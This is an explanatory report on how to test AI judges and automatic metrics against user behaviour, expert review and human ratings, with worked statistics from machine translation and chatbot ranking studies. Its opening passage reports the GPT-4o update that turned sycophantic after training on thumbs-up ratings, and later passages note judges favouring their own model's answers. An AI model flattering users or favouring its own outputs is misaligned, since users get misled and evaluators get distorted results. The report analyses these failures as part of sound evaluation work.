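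The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

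In this case the offline evaluations and the A/B tests agreed, but neither measured the problem, so a company that validated its judges by checking for such agreement would have counted the launch as a success. The testers' vague unease was better evidence than either set of results. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B results look good.

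### How far to trust what users do

Behavioural outcomes are a strong test when users can tell whether they got what they came for. For example, a customer whose replacement card never arrives will contact the bank again, however pleasant the chatbot was. Users also bring real requests in their own words and don't need guidelines written by the developer. Randomization removes many of the alternative explanations that make other comparisons hard to interpret.

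But even a simple measure can improve for the wrong reason. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise satisfaction with its AI agent by passing hard cases to people, so a judge tested against satisfaction alone could score well by favouring agents that hand off cases too early. Also measuring how often customers need a human would expose this.

User behaviour is also a coarse measure. *Automating Search Relevance Assessment at Scale with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), from the shopping site Allegro, notes that A/B tests show whether a change affects the business but don't directly measure how relevant each search result is. Sales also depend on prices and delivery times.

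For advice, factual answers and emotional support, users' immediate reactions are much weaker evidence. A user may give a thumbs-up to medical information that is confident but wrong. Meta's reward model was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

Waiting longer to measure user behaviour solves only part of the problem. Retention can fall when people tire of flattery, but a flattering chatbot might also keep them coming back. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies than an immediate reaction is. Even for immediate reactions, live tests can need very large samples. With a million prompts per policy, the confidence interval for Meta's 9.7% gain ran from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treated every prompt as independent, although many came from the same users.

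A company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months and compare their later outcomes with everyone else's. If the judge's scores and the early ratings were both higher for the new version but the later outcomes are no better, both measures missed something that affects those outcomes. By then the company may have replaced the model several times, so the result is more useful for correcting the judge than for deciding about that launch.

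## Slower expert review of rankings as the test

A patient may not notice that a chatbot's medical advice is wrong, but a doctor with half an hour and a reference book probably would. Slower expert review can therefore test an AI judge. The judge first ranks several systems, specialists later examine a sample of the same outputs more carefully, and the investigator compares the two rankings. Machine translation researchers have long tested automatic metrics against professional reviewers this way. The same design works for individual proposals, such as research plans competing for funding.

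### What makes the review fair

The experts should work without seeing the judge's scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders first scored answers to business cases on their own, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with an AI judge's. When they then reviewed the judge's grading, they rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Both figures can be accurate, since a grader may accept a score that differs from their own. But graders are much more likely to accept a judge's score than to give a similar one themselves, so a developer who reported only the 96% would make the judge look better than it is.

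The judge's scores shouldn't determine which outputs experts review either. If experts review only the outputs it scored highly, they never see the good ones it rejected. Any departure from a random sample can change the result. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, two people checked an automated grader on a random sample of requests and 21 others. The first person agreed with the grader on 92.9% of the random sample but on only 12 of the 21 others. The two people also agreed with each other less often on those 21, which were probably harder to grade.

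The investigator also needs to know how often experts agree with one another. Researchers often call this rate a ceiling, but a good judge can exceed it. Suppose each expert picks the better of two outputs with probability $a$, and the experts' mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If $a$ is 82%, two experts agree about 70% of the time, while a perfect judge would match either of them 82% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore a useful standard because it shows how well another expert would do, but a judge could score higher.

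Averaging several experts' scores removes some of the noise. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, human graders often disagreed about individual statements, but their average scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with an AI judge's scores over 59 evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to report the number of graders, their qualifications and how much they agreed.

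### An hour for each comparison

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals to compare AI models' work with a human expert's. The professionals weren't told who had produced which work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. An automated grader built on GPT-5 made the same kind of comparison.

The grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time, so the grader's margin over chance was roughly three quarters of the professionals' margin. If all mistakes were independent and there were no ties, these rates would mean that a professional picks the better work about 82% of the time and the grader about 74%.

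Both agreement rates were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from the human's. The grader did worse on work from OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own answers. An error that affects one company's models more than another's doesn't average out in a ranking.

Patwardhan and colleagues left 12 of the 220 published tasks out of the test because the grader couldn't grade them reliably. The professionals could sometimes guess which model had done the work, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. OpenAI released the grader but still recommends using human experts for grading.

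Agreement is much higher when experts only have to check facts. *MKA* (2026) used pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a calculated value was within tolerance. Its AI grader agreed with experts 96.2% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. That is excellent for most purposes, but the grader disagreed with an expert roughly 20 times as often as another expert did.

### Marketing ideas and a noisy panel

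AI judges have done much worse on creative work. For *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), Bhat, Browne and Bingemann asked 678 people who work in marketing and advertising to compare ideas that 16 models had written for 100 brands. The participants compared 11,012 pairs without knowing which models had written the ideas. Three AI judges then compared the same pairs, each with three different sets of instructions.

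The table shows the Spearman correlations between the judges' rankings of the models and the practitioners' ranking. Each range covers the three sets of instructions.

| Judge | Campaign ideas | Wild ideas | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.57 | 0.17 to 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.24 to 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.14 |

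Bhat and colleagues say the correlations are typically no higher than 0.35 and conclude that nobody should use such judges to select or rank models. The judges often put OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the practitioners as a whole put it near the middle. But practitioners in the United States also favored o3, unlike those in Britain and Australia, so the judges could have agreed more closely with a different panel.

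Noise in the practitioners' ranking may explain much of the disagreement. If the votes were spread evenly, each model took part in about 460 comparisons for each type of idea. With that many comparisons, if all 16 models were equally good, chance alone would make the top-ranked model appear to beat the bottom-ranked one about 57% of the time. The observed gap within one type of idea was rarely larger than that. A second panel of practitioners might not have matched the first much better than the judges did, although the correlations of around 0.6 for wild ideas suggest that some differences between models were real. Comparing the rankings from two random halves of the practitioners would show how much agreement was possible.

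### Judges that agree with one another

Expert review is expensive, so developers often use several AI judges and check whether they agree. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had four leading models grade 23 models' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian exams for magistrates. The judges' rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no overall agreement. This is equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of 0.98 between pairs of judges.

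No human examiner graded the answers. Competent graders would probably agree on much of the ranking, because the models' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10 and the judges all worked from the same official marking schemes. But four judges that ranked the models by answer length would also agree perfectly, with a W of 1. Pires and colleagues warn that judges can agree without being correct, and that theirs may reward formality or miss subtle errors of legal doctrine.

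They also gave GPT-5.2 the marking schemes and had it write answers, which the judges scored 9.96 on average. This shows that the judges can recognize an answer that covers the scheme, but not that an examiner would score the other answers as they did. Better evidence comes from OAB-Bench, an earlier benchmark of Brazilian bar exams, where AI grading correlated strongly with experts' scores, though that was a different exam.

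### Choosing between research proposals

For research proposals, even a stable expert opinion is hard to get. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI judges could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers from a pool of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

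Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. Afterwards the figure was 49% overall, but 68% for judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly confident judgments where the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals with an estimated agreement of 77%. They could test judges against these pairs, but the 77% applies to unusually clear cases.

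The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, made the same choice as the researchers on 60% of the pairs. This is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 judges that guessed independently would also score about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which makes luck a somewhat less likely explanation. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and all were within two standard deviations of chance.

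A score below chance can come from luck or from a consistent preference that the experts don't share. Fable 5 seems to have had such a preference. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but on only about a quarter of the 18 in which they answered the same question. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how closely a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

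The sample may also have put the judges at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 had filtered the proposals through several rounds of selection before the researchers saw them, so the remaining differences may have been ones similar models can't detect. The review also wasn't especially slow. The researchers had 150 minutes, including discussion, for each set of 15 proposals, which is ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

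Reviewers of finished papers have more information to judge from. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and labeled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Soundness is only part of what makes a proposal good. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than experts' reviews do. An AI judge with the same bias could agree closely with soundness scores but poorly with researchers' overall preferences.

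Recordings of the *TASTE* discussions show which disagreements a slower review could resolve. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty, and more time might not have changed that. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and someone would have to do the research to settle those.

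### When researchers carry out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to do just that. Each carried out a randomly assigned idea, written either by an expert or by a language model. In earlier studies, experts had sometimes rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones. This time, Si and colleagues compared experts' scores for the same ideas before and after the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes:

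| Quality | AI-written ideas | Expert-written ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers gave the AI-written ideas higher scores for expected effectiveness than the human-written ones, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the AI-written ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, though that difference is small enough to be due to chance. An AI judge that had predicted better results from the AI-written ideas would have agreed with the first reviews, but the second reviews would not have supported its prediction. The second reviewers could see experimental results, while the first often had to speculate about them. The second scores are still expert opinions, so later research could overturn them too.

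A model can also look better when judged by results than when judged by expert opinion. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals, but a model that fails to predict researchers' preferences may still be good at other parts of research.

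### When expert opinion is the last word available

Often nobody will carry out the rejected proposals, and a ranking of systems may be out of date before anyone learns how the work turned out. Expert review can replace the missing outcomes, but it tests only whether the judge predicts expert opinion. The value of that test depends on how well the experts predict what matters, and for some work they may no longer be able to tell which output is better.

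If the judge's scores correlate with the experts' at $r_1$, and the experts' scores correlate with the eventual outcome at $r_2$, the judge's correlation with the outcome must lie within

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}$$

If $r_1$ is 0.8 and $r_2$ is 0.5, the judge's correlation with the outcome could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. So when experts are only moderately good at predicting the outcome, a judge that agrees closely with them could predict it very well or not at all.

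A funder could narrow that range by paying for a small random sample of proposals, including some that both the judge and the experts ranked low. It could also pay for both proposals in a few pairs that the judge and the experts ranked in opposite orders, to see which predicted better. Where the disagreement is about values, such as how much novelty is worth, the funder has to decide whose preferences the judge should match, because no experiment can settle it.

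## Why a judge can rank systems well and single answers badly

Averaging many verdicts cancels out a judge's random mistakes. This is how Skywork Gemma 27B could rank models well in the Arena experiment even though it often disagreed with voters on single comparisons. Averaging doesn't remove other kinds of error, so a judge can also be right about most single answers and still rank two systems in the wrong order.

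### What averaging removes

Suppose system A gives the better answer on a share $p$ of prompts and system B on the rest. A judge picks the better answer with probability $a$ on every prompt. A wins a verdict when its answer is better and the judge is right, or when its answer is worse and the judge is wrong, so its judged win rate is

$$W = pa + (1-p)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{(2p-1)(2a-1)}{2}$$

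If $a$ is above ½, $W$ falls on the same side of ½ as $p$, so even a poor judge will order the systems correctly given enough prompts. With $p$ and $a$ both at 0.6, A's judged win rate is 52%. On 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the judge orders the systems correctly about 81% of the time. On 5,000 prompts, that rises to 99.8%.

A weak judge needs many more prompts than a good one. Its errors multiply A's lead over an even split by $2a-1$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy. Here that reduces the lead from 10 points to 2, and the number of prompts required grows with the inverse square of the lead. A perfect judge would need about 65 prompts to order these two systems correctly 95% of the time, and the judge that is right 60% of the time would need about 1,700.

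Now suppose the judge is right 55% of the time when A's answer is better and 65% of the time when B's is. Its accuracy on single items hardly changes, at 59%, but A's judged win rate falls to 47%, so the judge now tends to rank the worse system first. More data makes this error more likely. The judge gets the order wrong 91% of the time on 500 prompts, and on 5,000 it would get the order right only about once in 100,000 attempts.

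If the judge's accuracy is $a - \delta$ when A is better and $a + \delta$ when B is, then

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{(2p-1)(2a-1)}{2} - \delta$$

The bias $\delta$ lowers A's measured win rate by the same amount however many prompts the developer uses. In the example, a bias above 2 points reverses the ranking. A judge with 90% average accuracy could have a bias of almost 8 points without reversing it. But if A were better on only 52% of prompts, a bias above 0.4 points would reverse the 60% judge's ranking. Close comparisons therefore need a judge with very little bias. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that automatic rankings became much less accurate when the models were similar in quality, and that the judges best at picking the better output weren't always the best at ranking models.

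To estimate the bias $\delta$ directly with a standard error of 1 point, a developer would need roughly 1,200 labeled prompts on which A is better and another 1,200 on which B is better. About 65 labeled prompts would be enough to rank the two systems without the judge.

### Two levels of testing in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have documented this problem the longest. They call their automatic judges metrics. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with a human translation, called the reference. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare the translation's meaning with the reference's, using a language model's internal representations of the words. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings, and some recent metrics prompt a language model for a score.

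WMT, an annual machine translation conference, has tested metrics against human ratings since 2007. People rate the same translations that the metrics score, so the organizers have item labels and can test each metric on whole systems and on single segments (a sentence or paragraph of source text with its translation).

For the system-level test, the organizers average each system's scores and compare the metric's averages with the human averages. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) traces how the statistic used for this comparison has changed. WMT used Spearman correlation until 2013, then switched to Pearson because Spearman ignores how far apart two systems are. In 2021 it adopted pairwise accuracy, partly because a few outlier systems could dominate a Pearson correlation.

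Pairwise accuracy came into use through Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*. The argument for it is that people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems. For $N$ systems,

$$\text{PA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the metric and the human raters prefer the same system and 0 otherwise.

This treats a clear win and a near tie alike. Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how certain the two preferences are:

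$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - |q^h_{ij} - q^m_{ij}|\right)$$

Here $q^h_{ij}$ and $q^m_{ij}$ are p-values for system $i$ being better than system $j$, calculated from the human ratings and the metric's scores respectively. For each p-value, the researchers randomly swap the two systems' scores on individual segments and recalculate the difference between their averages, repeating this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give $i$ at least as large a lead as the real one. A value near 0 means $i$ is clearly better, a value near 1 means $j$ is, and 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable.

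Some invented pairs show the difference between the two measures.

| Human p-value | Metric's p-value | Credit under PA | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |

In the last row, neither the raters nor the metric can tell the systems apart, so a disagreement about which is ahead means little. On one set of WMT data, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, while the soft version gave each a different score. Across six datasets, Thompson and colleagues found that the soft version increased the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by 31% on average. WMT adopted the soft version in 2024.

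A high system-level score still depends on how the chosen systems differ. Human raters penalize translations for getting the meaning wrong (adequacy) and for reading badly (fluency). Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain that whichever quality varies more across the systems dominates the human ranking, and so determines which metrics look best. If adequacy had nine times the variance of fluency and the two were unrelated, a metric that perfectly measured only adequacy would correlate at 0.95 with the total, and one that perfectly measured only fluency would correlate at 0.32. If the systems differed mainly in fluency instead, the fluency metric would correlate better. Shayegh and Kazemi propose reweighting the systems so that the tester chooses the balance between the two qualities. The same concern applies to a judge that looks good on chatbots that differ mainly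 in style.

### Grouping scores for single translations

The result of the segment-level test can also depend heavily on which scores the researcher compares. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes three options. Let $h_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ be the human and metric scores for system $i$'s translation of segment $j$, with $N$ systems and $M$ segments, and let Corr be any measure of agreement.

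- **No grouping** compares all the translations at once: $\text{Corr}(\{h_{ij}, m_{ij}\}_{\text{all } i,j})$.
- **Grouping by item** compares translations of the same source text, then averages over texts: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \text{Corr}(\{h_{ij}, m_{ij}\}_{i=1}^{N})$.
- **Grouping by system** compares translations by the same system, then averages over systems: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \text{Corr}(\{h_{ij}, m_{ij}\}_{j=1}^{M})$.

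Like Landesberg's within-prompt correlation, grouping by item tests what matters when a developer chooses among several answers to one prompt.

Grouping by item makes ties important. WMT's expert raters mark each error in a translation and subtract points for it, so two translations without errors get the same score. In the English–German data for 2022, the raters' scores were tied for 53% of pairs of translations of the same text. The metric COMET-22 tied 1.3% of all such pairs, and a metric that prompted GPT-4 for a score tied 70%.

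Versions of Kendall correlation handle ties differently, but none of the established ones gives a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which human raters score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets six wrong. Yet one common version of Kendall gives the two metrics almost equal results, 0.78 and 0.77. A metric could also raise its average correlation by giving every translation of a difficult text the same score, because the correlation is undefined when all the scores for a text are equal, and researchers dropped such texts from the average.

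Deutsch and colleagues replaced Kendall with an accuracy that counts correct ties:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that the metric and the raters rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $T_{hm}$ counts pairs tied in both the human and metric scores, $T_h$ counts those tied only in the human scores, and $T_m$ counts those tied only in the metric scores. In the example, the two metrics now score 0.93 and 0.60.

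This would be unfair to metrics whose scores have many decimal places and almost never tie exactly. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats any two scores closer than a threshold $\epsilon$ as tied. A program tries the possible thresholds and keeps the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy on the test data itself. That threshold may not carry over to data with a different share of ties. Calibration can only add ties, so it can't separate two translations that a metric scored the same.

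These choices can greatly change how metrics rank. On the 2022 English–German data, the GPT-4 metric ranked 1st of 18 under one version of Kendall's tau, 15th under another that counts a metric's ties as errors, and 6th under calibrated accuracy. The range of scores was also narrow. A dummy metric that called every pair a tie had an accuracy of 0.534, and the best real metric had 0.605.

### Metrics that can't see what they need

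Researchers can check a segment-level test by running it on a metric that ought to fail. Perrella and colleagues introduced such metrics, called sentinel metrics, in 2024. One uses only the source text, another only the reference, and a third only the translation, so none can measure whether a translation is faithful to its source.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared the sentinels with other metrics on WMT's 2024 English–German data. Ranked by Pearson correlation across all translations, without grouping, the source-only sentinel came 13th of 26, ahead of YiSi-1 and BLEU. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Its correlation of 0.26 with the human scores came entirely from predicting which texts are hard to translate.

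Grouping by item put that sentinel at the bottom, as it should. But the sentinel given only the translation ranked 6th under calibrated accuracy, ahead of COMET-22. DiIanni and Deutsch think this is because the measure counts every pair equally. Small style errors are common and visible in the translation alone, and together they can outweigh rarer, more serious errors in meaning.

To test this, they built a perfect detector for each type of error and ranked the detectors by calibrated accuracy. The rankings had a correlation of 0.66 with how often each type occurred but only 0.30 with how severely the raters penalized it. They then tried their own measure, which calculates the score differences between translations of the same text, pools them across all texts and takes their Pearson correlation. With this measure, the correlation was 0.40 for frequency and 0.74 for severity. The translation-only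 sentinel also fell to 16th, but a single extreme score distorts the new measure more easily.

DiIanni and Deutsch also entered repeat ratings by people as if they were metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, these ranked 5th and 8th under calibrated accuracy and 1st and 2nd under the new measure. DiIanni and Deutsch count this in the new measure's favor because they assume that people rate translations better than metrics do. The result isn't conclusive, because individual ratings are noisy and a good metric can agree with one set of ratings better than another person does.

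A developer can make a sentinel for an AI judge by showing it only the reply, without the user's request. If the judge does almost as well on the test this way, the test can't show that the judge checks whether replies do what users asked.

### The 2025 results

WMT's 2025 evaluation tested judges at both the system level and the segment level, and the two tests had very different winners. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. The table covers the 14 pairs with reference translations. System-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy, and segment-level figures are calibrated accuracy grouped by item.

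| Metric | How it works | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3 with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | OpenAI's o3 without a reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares meaning with a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Compares characters with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
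| BERTScore | Compares meaning with a reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| Sentinel | Reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel | Reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models led at the system level. At the segment level, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places, and GPT-4.1 scored slightly below a sentinel metric that had no access to the source text.

Lavie and colleagues call the strong segment-level results of the simple metrics surprising. They suggest several possible causes: the source texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were longer and therefore fewer, and the languages and translation quality varied more than in earlier years. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy barely changed the system-level results. The language models also stayed ahead when the organizers left out translation systems that developers might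 have tuned to particular metrics.

The table suggests two further causes. One is access to a reference, which the simple metrics had and most of the language models didn't. With a reference, TASER's segment-level accuracy was 0.05 higher, which almost closed the gap with YiSi-1, while its system-level score rose by only 0.013. But the simple metrics' system-level scores were about 0.15 lower in languages with poor references, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower.

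Ties are probably the other cause. The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so its accuracy of 0.193 is the share of pairs that the human raters tied. A metric that ordered every pair at random would be right on about half of the other pairs, or 40% overall. Claude 4 was right on only 35%. It ranked whole systems very well, so it is unlikely to have ordered single translations worse than chance. More likely, it often gave the same score to two translations that the raters scored differently. Those ties count as errors on single pairs, but they affect a system's average much less, because the remaining verdicts still favor the better system.

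A different test on single translations supports this explanation. Lavie and colleagues checked how well each metric identified catastrophic translations, which human raters had scored below 10 out of 100. Some were in the wrong language or script. Claude 4 had the best average of any automatic metric across six languages, although its accuracy on pairs was among the lowest. For translations into Serbian, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was 73%, compared with 86% for a second human rater and 17% for chrF. Claude 4 could apparently spot large differences in quality, but its scores were too coarse to separate similar translations.

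### Judges that exaggerate and judges that play favorites

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI judges rank whole chatbot systems. The 48 judges were eight reward models, plus ten language models that were each prompted in four ways. Every judge scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts, which produced 1.5 million scores. The researchers compared each judge's ranking of the systems with a ranking based on people's votes on similar prompts in Chatbot Arena.

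The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, used a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the Arena's, so it put about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. As in other studies, judges that did better on labeled pairs weren't always better at ranking systems.

How the judge was asked to rate answers mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Averaged over the language models, asking for a score from 0 to 100 gave a correlation of 0.75, and the five-step scale gave 0.74. Comparing each answer with one from a fixed older model gave 0.71, and using the judge's probability of answering yes to "Is this a good response?" gave 0.68. The numerical scores contained many ties, which again did little harm to the averages.

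Many judges also exaggerated the differences between systems, a tendency that Gera and colleagues call decisiveness. When people preferred one system to another about 80% of the time, the verdicts of Llama 3.1 405B often gave the preferred system a win rate above 90%. Random errors can't explain this exaggeration, because they pull win rates towards 50% in the averaging formula.

Noise in the human votes might explain why the judge shows a wider gap between systems than human voters do. Suppose one system gives the better answer 95% of the time. Voters who are right 83% of the time would give it a win rate of 80%, and a judge that is right 95% of the time would give it 90%. But the judge could also be recognizing the style of strong systems and favoring their answers even when a particular one is worse. Gera and colleagues say they can't decide between these explanations. In either case,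 the wider gap makes it easier to rank the systems with fewer prompts, but favoring a style would make the judge less useful for single answers.

A judge's bias towards a system is measured here as how far the system's win rates under the judge exceed its win rates in the Arena, averaged over opponents and corrected for the judge's decisiveness. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which ranked 27th in the Arena but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Because many judges shared these biases, averaging their verdicts wouldn't remove them. Some judges favored answers from their own underlying model, but not consistently.

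Across the judges, ranking quality correlated at 0.55 with decisiveness and at −0.56 with how much the bias varied from system to system. Decisiveness and bias were almost unrelated. These correlations with ranking quality fit the averaging formula, in which a larger judged gap between systems helps the ranking and a bias towards one of them hurts it. However, the Arena is an imperfect standard, and its voters didn't see the answers the judges scored, so some of the apparent bias may come from the votes or the prompts.

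### When imperfect scores are enough to find the ranking

A developer with unlimited prompts but no labels would know exactly how often a judge gives each score to each system. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when these frequencies are enough to recover the true ranking of the systems.

If the judge only passes or fails answers, the conditions are mild. Suppose it passes correct answers at rate $t$ and incorrect ones at rate $f$. A system that is correct on a share $\pi$ of prompts then has a pass rate of

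$$\pi t + (1 - \pi) f = f + \pi\,(t - f)$$

If a judge passes a larger share of correct answers than of incorrect ones, and both shares are the same for every system, a more accurate system gets a higher pass rate. The developer can then rank the systems without knowing either share. Suppose the judge passes 70% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones. A system that is correct 70% of the time has a pass rate of 64%, and one that is correct 60% of the time has a pass rate of 62%. If the judge instead passed 60% of the second system's incorrect answers, that system's pass rate would be 66% and it would wrongly rank first.

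Vossler and colleagues also allow for a judge that treats its own answers differently. The ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four systems, provided each judge treats all other systems alike.

With three or more possible scores, even a judge that treats every system identically may not be enough. An invented example shows why. A judge scores answers from 1 to 3, with these results:

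| | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| System B | 35% | 25% | 40% |

If the judge is always right, B is better, with an average of 2.05 to A's 2.00. But suppose the judge gives a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2, and is right about all the others. Then 75% of A's answers and 31% of B's deserve a 2, and A is better, with a true average of 2.15 to B's 2.11. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which of these judges they have, however many prompts they add.

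Judges with finer scales can still rank systems well in practice, as in *JuStRank*. The problem arises when systems are close and their scores are distributed differently, as in the example. If one system gets mostly 3s and another mostly 1s, their order is clear under almost any plausible assumption about the judge.

Vossler and colleagues tested on five benchmarks how much their rankings depended on assuming that judges treat systems alike. On three of them, the ranking hardly changed when they let judges treat systems very differently, and its correlation with the original stayed above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition math problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test. Answers on MMLU Pro are either right or wrong, so having only two scores didn't protect the ranking from a judge whose errors vary between systems.

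Ordinary error bars don't include this uncertainty. A common method, the bootstrap, redraws the prompts at random many times to see how much the ranking changes, so it accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not for faults in the judge. On MMLU Pro, 95% intervals from the bootstrap contained the true rank of only 47% of the models. Vossler and colleagues' intervals, which also allow for unknown faults in the judge, were wider and contained the true rank of every model. On Omni-MATH, their intervals contained the true rank of 74% of the models, which is twice the bootstrap's 37% but well short of 95%.

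## How much a ranking of a few systems can show

If a judge scores a million answers from five systems, the correlation between its ranking and the outcome is still computed from five points. Scoring more answers makes each system's average more precise, but it doesn't show whether the judge would rank other systems equally well, because the sample size for that question is the number of systems.

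### Counting systems instead of items

Five systems can be ranked in 120 possible orders. A judge that ordered them at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the outcome perfectly, so a perfect match is fairly good evidence that the judge isn't guessing. An imperfect match is much weaker evidence. The support company's judge reversed two of the ten pairs, for a Kendall correlation of 0.60, and 14 of the 120 orders do at least that well. Without the obviously bad system E, 9 of the 24 possible orders do at least as well as the judge's.

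Ruling out guesswork also says little about how good the judge is. The usual way to get a range of plausible values is Fisher's method, which gives a 95% interval of

$$\tanh\left(\text{arctanh}(r) \pm 1.96 \times \frac{c}{\sqrt{n - b}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation and $n$ is the number of systems. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, which makes the errors roughly normal. For Pearson, $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 3. For Spearman, $c$ is $\sqrt{1 + r^2/2}$ and $b$ is 3. For Kendall, $c$ is 0.66 and $b$ is 4.

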